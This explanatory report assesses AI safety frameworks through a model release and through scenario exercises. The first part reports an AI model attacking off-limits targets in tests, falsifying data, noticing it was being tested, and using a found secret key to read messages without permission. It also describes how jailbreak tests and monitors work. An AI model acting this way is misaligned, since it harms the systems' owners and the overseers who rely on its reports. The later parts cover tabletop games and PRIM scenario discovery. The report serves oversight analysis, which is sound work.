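For the first danger, OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

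The comparison probably favours Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the release, says that the company builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier models, so those models do badly on them. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the tricks.

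The refusal rate is also a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed. OpenAI tested the model without the extra filters that make the public version harder to attack, but a real attacker can keep trying. If twenty attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but persistence clearly helps. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra against attackers that changed their approach during a conversation, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

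For the second danger, OpenAI based a test on the July incident. Its researchers took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, planted decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure, and watched whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving its task. They ran the test without cybersecurity safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

Astra solved the task only 1.3% of the time. This makes the absence of attacks on the planted services more impressive, because the July models had started to cheat when they were stuck. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys resembling this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The test covered only two planted services, and OpenAI accepts that zero attacks on them does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

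The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result in a similar setting. It placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When the instructions said more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500.

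Astra could not reach any real systems, and its reasoning often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell how often the model would behave this way in reality. Still, in both OpenAI's test and AISI's first version, Astra had to infer that the targets were off limits. It left all of OpenAI's decoys alone but attacked a fair number of AISI's simulated targets. A model's avoidance of one kind of target is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid another.

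Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In one simulation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates like this were not substantial evidence in either direction. The testing period was short, and in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra was allowed to think, its reasoning mentioned that it was being tested.

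To approximate ordinary work more closely, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret access key and used it to read messages without asking permission. The improvement looks real, but Astra still sometimes overstepped its instructions in everyday work.

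OpenAI's remaining protection is monitoring. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems, which can alert staff. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. It now requires this monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve both tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule like this would have covered the tests in July.

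OpenAI extended similar monitoring to the public version of Astra, but acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI treats monitoring as a second layer of protection and relies mainly on the model's own alignment, so the uncertainty in the alignment tests matters a great deal. At first, the company also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

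### Whether the framework worked

One argument that OpenAI's safety commitment worked is that the company slowed work on its most capable model and held back its largest training run for weeks, at what it called great cost. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities, and contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which had withdrawn its own promise to pause six months earlier.

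OpenAI also applied the Critical label when it might have found reasons not to. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a widely used web browser and an operating system without expert guidance. The attack on the browser's official release took 41 hours, including 29 hours on a version that turned out to lack some protections. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Although Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category. A company determined to avoid the label could have relied on Irregular's result and asked for more tests, but OpenAI accepted the label and the obligations that came with it.

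How much OpenAI gave up is less clear, because it had not announced a release date for Astra and outsiders cannot work out how long the delay was. The run it restarted on 28 August was for later versions and did not hold up the September release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging releases, "but neither is stopping".

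The case that the framework fell short starts in July. By the time OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, less capable models had already broken into another company. The framework's strictest rules apply only when a model's capabilities cross a certain threshold, and those models had not crossed it. OpenAI closed many of the gaps in its research environments only after the break-in exposed them. Other developers had similar weaknesses. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, yet after OpenAI's disclosure it found that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

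One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argued that OpenAI had not taken it seriously enough. The critique said the company's technical report had some sensible remedies but little reflection, and treated a deep problem as mostly routine. It also complained that the report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. That is a fair criticism of the report, though OpenAI's accompanying blog post quoted a good deal of the reasoning.

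The other weakness is that OpenAI itself decided Astra was ready. As the framework provides, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. Both work for a company that profits from the release, and under the framework the group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. AISI, Apollo and Irregular supplied evidence, but none of them had the power under the framework to stop the release. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of what its alignment tests could not establish, so readers got some of the caveats only after the release decision.

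A review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepts that Astra is at the Critical level but finds several of OpenAI's claims about its alignment unjustified. The reviewer suspects that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment is a warning sign. The available evidence cannot show whether this is right, because a model that behaves well out of care can get the same score as one that behaves well because the situation looks like a test.

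On balance, the framework was of little use until OpenAI had recognised that a model was dangerous. It then gave the company a reason to restrict Astra and a public commitment that would have been embarrassing to ignore. But it did not lead anyone to protect the July tests, even though OpenAI had written in 2025 that a model skilled at cyberattacks and able to work alone might get past its isolation and monitoring. Outsiders could have better judged whether Astra was safe enough to release if OpenAI had published its Critical standard before having a model to measure against it.

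OpenAI said in August that its revised framework would bring together safeguards across training and deployment, which could close the gap that mattered in July. It also said it intended to involve outside organisations, but did not say whether any of them could block a release.

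## Testing a plan with written scenarios and exercises

OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model might escape its isolation, and this happened in July 2026. The warning was too general to act on because OpenAI did not specify which work was exposed or who should protect it. Planners can get from a general worry to specific weaknesses by writing a detailed story about the future, or having people act one out, and looking for the point where the plan stops working.

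### Writing a future in which the plan succeeds

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) recommends that anyone with a proposal write a plausible, step-by-step scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best, given what the others are doing. The scenario fails where the writer can't say what happens next, or where someone has to act against their own interests for no apparent reason.

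Describing how a plan succeeds can help find ways it could fail, because the writer has to include everything that must go right. A disaster scenario needs only one thing to go wrong, so it can leave out the other things the plan depends on.

One of the AI Futures Project's examples is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose an American company is using a powerful model to speed up its research 50-fold but doesn't know whether the model is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the model if it continues, but it will lose its lead if it stops. The law may have prevented some risky releases earlier in the scenario, but it has little bearing on this decision. A supporter could reply that the law is meant for other dangers, such as criminal misuse. The group accepts that reply because the two sides are then at least arguing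 about which future to expect.

In another example, the group was writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, and realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed what they thought governments should do first.

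One reader objected that the equilibrium question is useless when leaders act on ego or whim, as the reader thought President Trump had done over tariffs. The objection is a fair warning against treating governments as perfectly rational. The group answers that people in a story may act against their interests if the writer explains why.

### A promise to withhold a model

A company can test its safety framework in the same way. Suppose it promises in January to withhold any dangerous model until safeguards are ready. In June, its staff find that a new model can attack power grids. The chief executive holds the model back while engineers spend four months building better filters and monitoring. The company releases the model in October, and no one is hurt.

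That story depends on at least eight assumptions:

- Staff test the model before anyone uses it for risky work, and the tests bring out what it can do.
- The people responsible for declaring that it has crossed the threshold do so promptly, although this will cost the company money.
- The model does no harm inside the company while it waits.
- Nobody steals it.
- Engineers know what would count as adequate safeguards and can build them in four months.
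- No rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, or the delay is worthwhile even if one does.
- Investors, customers and staff put up with the wait.
- The company's leaders neither rewrite the promise nor declare the safeguards ready too soon.

Several of these have already failed in practice. OpenAI's models did harm while still in testing, and Anthropic rewrote its promise before it had decided what its highest levels of safeguards would be.

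Asking about equilibrium also helps to show when the promise is likely to fail. In June the chief executive has good reasons to hold the model back, since the delay has cost little so far and a scandal would be expensive. By September a rival has released something similar and customers are leaving. The chief executive now has a reason to decide that the half-finished filters are good enough, and nothing in the story prevents this, because the same person judges the safeguards and answers for the lost revenue. The promise is therefore more likely to fail in its third month than on its first day. If the safeguards took eighteen months instead of four, it would be hard to write a believable version in which the company waited.

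The writer can then try to repair the plan by adding an earlier step, as the AI Futures Project did with verification. For example, in January the company could publish the standard its safeguards must meet and appoint an outsider to check them. The September scene would go differently if the outsider could block the release, but it might not if the outsider could only write a critical report.

Finishing such a story does not prove that the plan is good. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client is right to demand but which is not enough to win the contract. For modest measures that were never meant to solve everything, the group has a variant in which the writer looks for a future where the measure makes a difference, then asks how likely that future is and how contrived the story had to be to reach it. This variant suits most company frameworks,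 because each covers only one developer among many.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a recommendation written as a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is to do this by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

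Readers soon found branches that the authors had missed or dismissed. One pointed out that the US government never takes over the AI companies, although the story gives politicians strong motives to do so. Another, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, questioned the claim that China would not bother with a secret AI project in breach of the deal. The authors had put such a project's chance of success below 10%. The reader replied that even if the project failed, China would gain from joining the deal and cheating, because the deal would slow the Americans down. This reader used the equilibrium question well, and could ask it only because the authors had made a specific claim about what China would do.

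Readers may complain that scenarios this detailed are far-fetched. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that unlikely things do happen and that a scenario without any would be even less likely. He is right about scenarios in general, but a plan that works only if one particular unlikely thing happens is fragile. The writer should therefore mark which unlikely events the ending depends on and which only add detail.

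### Five futures for 2030

A single scenario describes only one path, and its writer may become too attached to it. The foresight team at the UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for its report *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The report starts from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and remain highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, how widely access to it spreads, how secure it is, how much people use it, how many workers it displaces and how far countries cooperate. The team gave each factor a scale from 1 to 5 between two plausible extremes for 2030.

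The team developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It identified five uncertainties and considered only the two extremes of each, which gave 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense. That left 13, and experts voted for five of them. For the 2026 edition, the team separated job losses from adoption as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the stories.

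| Story | AI in 2030 | Safety and access |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures contain most harms |
| **Open Frontier** | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Freely available models nearly match the best private ones, and misuse is widespread |
| **Augmented Growth** | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | International standards keep most systems secure |
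| **Transformation Economy** | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems are generally safe but displace many workers |
| **Take-Off** | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US controls access, and AI systems hide goals of their own |

Six uncertainties with two extremes each make 64 combinations (2⁶), so five stories cover about 8% of them. If each uncertainty can take any score from 1 to 5, there are 15,625 combinations (5⁶), and the stories cover one in 3,125.

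This makes the coverage look worse than it is. Many combinations are implausible, a future that scores 3 for security looks much like one that scores 4, and the team expects the real future to mix elements from several stories. But at least one important future is missing, because none of the five stories describes AI that outperforms experts at almost everything and that anyone can download. AI reaches that level only in Take-Off, where the US controls access to it. A company would achieve least by withholding its own model in the missing future, and it would never have to consider that future if it tested its framework against these five stories alone.

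The Government Office for Science does not present its set of scenarios as complete. It gives no likelihoods, and it encourages policy teams to write narrower scenarios for their own areas. It also warns that the scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, which may be wrong. The team left out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can add their own policy to a scenario and see what changes. A company could usefully do the same by writing a scenario without its framework, then adding the framework to see whether it changes the ending.

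Writing more stories helps only up to a point. Convergence Analysis, a research group, says that people reasoning by hand can usually handle at most four to six uncertainties. It describes a study of European competition law in which Hua and Belfield chose variables with 486 possible combinations, then mostly judged the law against one variable at a time. That is manageable, but it misses failures that need two conditions at once, like the broken filter and the backlog of alerts. Another team had 14 variables with 15,116,544 possible combinations, which it reduced to four stories by surveying experts and using a computer.

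### Scoring where a policy gives no answer

Scenarios usually end in a discussion, and two groups discussing the same policy may come away with different impressions. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, replaced the discussion with fixed scoring rules. These assessed only whether people could work out from a university's published documents what to do about a new kind of AI use.

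Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and fixed the collection on 20 July 2026, before scoring anything. The 15 scenarios came in five groups of three, with the AI becoming more independent at each step within a group. In one group, the AI privately helps a student follow a lecture, then attends in the student's place, then represents the student in an appeal. Testing every scenario on every university gave 75 cases.

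Each case received a score from 0 to 3 on six questions:

- Do the documents recognise this kind of situation?
- Do they name someone to decide, and give that person criteria?
- Are the rules consistent with each other?
- Can an affected person follow a procedure?
- Do the rules protect the rights and interests at stake?
- Can the university notice change and revise its rules?

Poudyal classed a case as having no clear answer if it scored 0 for recognition, procedure or protection, or 0 or 1 for authority. Poudyal did not add the scores up, because even excellent principles don't help a student if nobody has the authority to decide.

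The documents gave no clear answer in 55 of the 75 cases. They gave one in 16 of the 25 cases where AI only assisted a person, in four where a person delegated a task to it, and in none where it acted on its own. Every case had at least a generic role in charge, such as a committee or a lecturer. But in 50 cases the documents did not give that role sufficient criteria or a sufficient process for deciding, so appointing another committee would not fix the problem.

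The exact numbers call for caution because Poudyal wrote the scenarios and scored every case alone, and a second person might have scored them differently. The rules for passing were also strict, and university staff may have internal procedures or improvise well.

Much of the method would carry over to a company's safety framework. An assessor could use the framework's text as it stood on a certain date and write scenarios in which a model does the same activity with increasing independence. In the first scenario, the model attempts cyberattacks in a test while an engineer watches. In the next, hundreds of copies do so overnight and staff read the logs in the morning. In the last, the model designs and runs the tests itself. Because OpenAI's 2025 framework had a gap around tests, a strict assessor might have given the overnight scenario a 0 for protection more than a year before the Hugging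 Face break-in. Unless another document fills in the details, Google's unnamed "governance function" would probably score 1 for authority, which is enough to fail every case that depends on a release decision.

The assessor would have to repeat the work whenever the company changed its framework, which Anthropic did five times between February and July 2026. A company that did the scoring itself would learn more than outsiders, who could score only its public documents and not its internal procedures.

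However, the scores identify gaps in a document and can miss rules that are clear but wrong. A framework that plainly allowed the chief executive to release a dangerous model behind a weak filter could score well on authority and procedure. This kind of test also doesn't include anyone who puts pressure on the plan, such as a rival that releases a competing model halfway through or an impatient executive who looks for a loophole.

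### Intelligence Rising

In a tabletop exercise, people play the actors in an imagined crisis, which tests a plan against opponents who are trying to win. Much of the published experience with AI exercises comes from a game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

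Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. In each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others are doing. Teams can keep some of their choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice, and tells the teams. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

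The most important finding for safety frameworks is that no team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The choice came at the end of the game, when a team was about to deploy AI powerful enough to transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Players in the company roles spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but then often neglected safety research until the last moment or tried to get someone else to pay for it.

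In the few games in which teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. The facilitators report that pausing earlier, before anyone reached the most advanced AI, frequently led to better outcomes, though they add that such early caution may be less realistic. Their finding fits the story of the withheld model, in which waiting was easier in June than in September. It suggests that a framework should force decisions early, while they are easier to make.

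It would be a mistake to treat the lack of delays in these 43 past games as a forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, but well before anything like the game's final turn, when a team believes it is weeks from winning everything, and no company has yet faced the decision of whether to delay at that point.

### A crisis in two turns

RAND, a policy research institute, ran shorter exercises with people much closer to government power. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

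In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. This gives ministers some leverage over the developer, but using it would mean damaging a national champion and admitting that they backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The ministers' leverage over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use because criminals can switch to the other model.

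The officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis. The participants' priorities for the future included agreeing on thresholds in advance and having independent technical experts.

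The second turn is well designed because it changes one important external condition and lets the players find out which of their measures depended on it. A company could run the same exercise on its own framework. In the first turn, its managers would use filters, account closures and restricted access to handle a model that had crossed a threshold. In the second, a rival would publish a similar model for anyone to download. Filters and account closures work only on a company's own service, so the managers would have to decide whether to keep them, relax them under a competitor clause or do something else, such as warn the likely victims. Most of them have probably never had to make that decision with a rival's model already available.

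### What a single game can show

Humans easily won one game in the AI Futures Project's series of exercises, in which the American government was competent, took the danger from AI very seriously and led an international agreement to pause. The AIs easily won another, in which China was the competent and worried country instead and everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected they would in reality.

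Someone who played in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, and could expect to win the race if the talks failed. China was therefore willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the danger. This second case suggests that a plan relying on one determined government to bring about a pause can fail if that government is behind in the race, which the American game alone would not have shown.

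But two games are too few to establish that this was the cause. The Chinese game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to negotiate, and another participant thought the Chinese team could have pushed much harder for an early deal. The player in charge of the AIs also drew their goals from a range that included friendly and hostile ones, so luck may have played a part. Finding out would require playing each version many times while keeping everything else the same.

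Exercises are hard to repeat many times because each one needs a group of people. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) needed 119 participants to run ten exercises on a single scenario about AI and biological threats. Even ten games can miss a flaw in a plan. If a plan fails in one game out of ten on average, there is a 35% chance that all ten will go well (0.9¹⁰). AI models could play the roles instead, which would make it practical to run hundreds of games, provided that the models behave enough like people.

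A single game can still reveal a weakness that nobody had thought of. In the Chinese game, the AI companies' safety tests checked for blatant misbehaviour, so AIs that wanted power but observed some ethical limits passed. During a power struggle inside one company, much depended on who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. A real company can check who is able to change its system prompts, and whether anyone would notice, without knowing how likely such a struggle is.

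### Facilitators and vivid stories

The people who run an exercise strongly influence its results. The same three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the 43 games and drew the lessons from them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Their finding that governments react too slowly is therefore partly a product of the rules. The absence of delays is stronger evidence because the facilitators offered that option, although the conditions for winning may have encouraged teams to press on. The lessons also depend partly on memory, because the facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the games.

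Facilitators also have to judge in seconds whether a clever move succeeds, so a player who tests an unusual safeguard may learn only whether the facilitator thinks it would work. Running the same scenario with different facilitators would at least show how much the outcome depends on their opinions.

Psychologists have found that people rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, and the AI Futures Project warns that a writer who has described a future in painstaking detail may overestimate its chances. Exercises also favour dramatic events, since a routine oversight would be unlikely to hold twelve players' attention for an afternoon. The games described here included a blockade of Taiwan, missile strikes on data centres and nuclear weapons. But the actual break-in at Hugging Face happened in large part because a monitoring rule left out one type of test and a warning in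 May never reached the right managers.

Defenders of these methods reply that the aim is to discover possible failures, not to measure how often they happen. Their own claims are consistent with this. The Government Office for Science refuses to give likelihoods, and the AI Futures Project treats a finished story only as a minimum requirement. The reply also answers most complaints about small numbers and unlikely plots, since one believable story is enough to expose a decision that nobody is responsible for making.

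It does not deal with vividness, which affects which failures people think of in the first place. If planners spend their time on coups and blockades, they may never look at the alert queue. Deliberately commissioning dull stories would partly correct this. For each of the eight assumptions behind the withheld model, someone could write a page on how that assumption fails through ordinary neglect, for example because the only qualified tester is on holiday or because the monitoring excludes a certain kind of job. The AI Futures Project considers even a one-page scenario better than nothing. Generating futures by computer reduces the bias further, because a program combines dull conditions as readily as dramatic ones, though people must still choose which conditions to include.

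## Searching simulated futures for the conditions of failure

Five scenarios cover only a few of the futures in which a company might have to carry out its safety framework, and even ten exercises can miss a flaw. Robust Decision Making, a planning method from RAND, uses a computer model to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures and identify what the failures have in common. Lempert (2025), one of its developers, writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

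Choosing the plan that does best in the likeliest future, as planners often do, works badly under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on how a system works or on the odds of its outcomes. Suppose half of a company's managers expect a rival to catch up in two months and the other half expect it to take a year. A plan made for the average, seven months, may fail in both of the futures they expect. With Robust Decision Making, the managers first find out where each plan fails, and debate the odds only if their choice depends on them. A plan is robust if it does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in any given one.

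### From a plan to a set of failing runs

RAND applied the method to a proposed requirement that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. Its announcement, *Major progress in technology needed for 25 percent renewable energy use* (2008), said that the country would need dramatic technical progress to meet it without significantly raising costs for consumers. In 2010 Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert used the same model to show how analysts could describe the futures in which the requirement would be expensive.

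Analysts begin such a study by setting out the goals and the options, which here were affordable renewable energy and the 25% requirement. They then list the uncertain inputs and give each a range. Bryant and Lempert listed nine, including how much biomass (plant material for making fuel) the country could supply and how much people would cut their energy use when prices rose. A computer model calculates the results, in this case the cost, from the inputs and the policy.

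The computer then picks a value for every input, runs the model, records the result and repeats this with new values. Bryant and Lempert's data contain 882 runs. Analysts usually treat all values in a range as equally likely because they do not know the real odds. Random draws can leave gaps in a range, so many analysts use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into as many slices as there are runs and takes one value from each slice.

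Next, the analysts draw a failure line, which sorts the runs into successes and failures. In the energy case, the 89 runs of interest were those in which the requirement was costly. They made up about 10% of the runs, but this is not the probability that the policy would be costly, because the share depends on the ranges the analysts chose. Ranges with more unfavourable values would have produced more costly runs, even with no change in real conditions.

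The search results also depend on where analysts set the threshold for failure. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, describes a climate study by Lamontagne and colleagues with 5.2 million runs and 24 uncertain parameters. They classed a future as intolerable if warming exceeded 2°C in 2100, if cutting emissions cost more than 3% of world output, or if climate damage exceeded 2% of it. A future with 2.1°C of warming therefore counts as a failure, while a nearly identical one with 1.9°C may count as a success. Doss-Gollin warns students that a different definition of failure can change which uncertainties matter. Analysts can check for this by moving the thresholds slightly and repeating the search.

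### Describing the failures

A policymaker can't do much with a list of 89 costly runs, each with nine numbers. Scenario discovery is the search for a short description that fits most of the failing runs and few of the others. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) uses "scenario" to mean a set of conditions in which a policy performs poorly, whereas the word ordinarily means a story about the future.

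The description usually takes the form of a box, which sets upper or lower limits on a few inputs and leaves the rest free. Analysts judge a box by two fractions:

- Coverage is the number of failing runs in the box divided by the number of failing runs in the whole sample.
- Density is the number of failing runs in the box divided by the number of all runs in the box.

Analysts also want the box to limit as few inputs as possible, so that people can understand and remember it. The three aims conflict. A larger box usually has higher coverage but lower density, and achieving high levels of both generally requires limiting more inputs or using more boxes.

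The conflict is visible in the energy data, which Bryant shared with the developers of a free software package. Their tutorial, EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, repeats the search with slightly different software and gets slightly different numbers from the original paper. These are some of the boxes it produces:

| Inputs limited | Runs in the box | Costly runs in the box | Coverage | Density |
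|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 882 | 89 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Three | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Four | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Six | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Every run in the box with six limits is costly, but the box leaves out 44 of the 89 costly runs. A government that prepared only for the conditions in that box would be unprepared for about half of the failures. A danger that depends on six things at once is also hard to explain.

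The box with three limits is easier to use. It contains the runs in which biomass supply is in the lower 56% of its range, the price of a fallback supply is in the upper 45% of its range, and demand responds only weakly to price. In these runs, a 10% rise in price reduces demand by about 2% to 4%, whereas elsewhere in the sample it can reduce demand by as much as 8%. The requirement is costly in about 72% of these runs, compared with 10% of all runs.

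The best box depends on what the planner would do when conditions fall inside it. If the response takes little effort, such as an extra check before a release, it makes sense to choose a box with high coverage and accept false alarms. A company that would respond by stopping work for months will want a box with higher density.

### Peeling away the safe runs

The most common tool for finding boxes is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run and shrinks it through a process called peeling. It considers cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each input's range, which gives 18 possible slices with nine inputs. It makes the cut that leaves the highest density in the remaining box, then repeats.

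In the energy case, each cut removed about 10% of the runs still in the box. The first cut reduced 882 runs to about 794, the second left about 714, and reaching 45 took roughly 28 cuts. The method is "patient" because each cut removes few runs, which limits the damage from a bad one. Halving the number of runs each time would leave only 55 after four cuts.

PRIM keeps every box it makes, from the largest to the smallest, and the analyst chooses among them. Bryant and Lempert looked closely at one from well before the end of the sequence. It corresponds to the box with four limits in the table. The software can then add thin slices back, a step called pasting, in case an earlier cut removed too much.

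Once the analyst has chosen a box, PRIM sets aside the runs in it and searches the rest, in case the plan can also fail in a different way. In the tutorial, the three-limit box left 787 runs, of which 21 were costly. The best new box had a density of only 0.35, below the user's minimum of 0.8, so the search stopped. (The tutorial calls the 0.35 coverage, but it works out as 17 runs out of 48 and cannot be a share of 21, so it must be density.) The three-limit box therefore covers about three-quarters of the costly futures, and PRIM found no acceptable box for the rest. For a safety framework, the unexplained failures would deserve as much attention as the others. With only 21 of them, someone could read through them one at a time.

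PRIM looks only one cut ahead, so it can miss the best box, as Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) explain in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*. Suppose a plan fails when exactly one of two conditions is present. Every slice at the edge of either input then contains about the same share of failures, so PRIM's first cuts depend on luck. Kwakkel and Cunningham therefore run PRIM on many random variations of the data and keep the best boxes.

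Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, makes the related criticism that PRIM optimises only density, although analysts also care about coverage and simplicity and must deal with those afterwards. This limitation does less harm when an analyst reviews the whole sequence of boxes than when they just accept the last one.

### Limits that appear by chance

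The last few cuts are the least reliable. The first slice in the energy case contained about 88 runs, but slices near the end contained about five, so a single additional costly run among those five changes the slice's density by 20 percentage points. PRIM also picks the best of 18 slices each time, so some slices will look good by luck, and a box may end up with a limit on an input unrelated to the failures.

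Bryant and Lempert added a test that estimates how likely the box's density would be if a given limit made no difference. For example, one limit is on the cost of cellulosic fuel, which is made from woody plants and crop waste. Without that limit, the box contains 95 runs, of which 68, or 71.6%, are costly. With it, the box contains 87 runs, of which 67 are costly. If the limit were irrelevant, those 87 runs would be like a random draw in which each has a 71.6% chance of being costly. Such a draw would contain about 62 costly runs on average, and 67 or more about 16% of the time. The improvement could easily be luck, so the tutorial drops the limit, reducing the box from four limits to three.

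The other limits pass easily, with a corresponding probability of about five in a million for biomass supply and far smaller ones for the fallback price and the response of demand.

Bryant calls these results "quasi-p-values". An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher chose the limit before seeing the data, but PRIM chose it because it performed well on the same data, so the probabilities are too low. This hardly matters when the probability is five in a million, but 4% is weak evidence that an input matters.

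A second check is to run PRIM again on random parts of the data and count how often it limits each input. By default, the *sdprim* function in Bryant's sdtoolkit software does this ten times, using half of the runs each time. In the tutorial's ten repeats, PRIM always limited the three inputs that had passed the other test. It limited cellulosic yield and electricity coproduction (making power alongside fuel) in two repeats each, and never limited two oil market inputs.

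But it limited cellulosic cost in nine of the ten repeats, so the two checks give different results for that input. The cost may have a small real effect. The result may also come from a coincidence in the full sample, which would tend to turn up in most of the halves because the repeats all reuse the same 882 runs. The simplest way to find out is to run the model again with new values, which can't be done with historical cases, and see whether the limit still raises the density.

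### Decision trees and rule extraction

Some analysts use a decision tree instead of PRIM. The common version, Classification and Regression Trees (CART), splits the runs into two groups at some value of one input, then repeatedly splits the resulting groups. It chooses each split to make the outcomes within each group as uniform as possible. One measure of how mixed a group is, 2*p*(1 − *p*), uses the share of failures in the group, *p*. It is 0 when all the runs turn out the same way and 0.5 when half of them fail.

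On the energy data, the tree in EMA Workbench's tutorial sorted the runs into eight groups. In the worst group, 54 of the 84 runs were costly, giving it a coverage of 0.61 and a density of 0.64. PRIM's box with three limits has higher coverage and density, but the tree's group limits only two inputs. The tree also showed where the policy was safe, since three of its groups, with 618 of the 882 runs between them, contained no costly runs. A company could use a result like that to decide which combinations of conditions it can worry about less.

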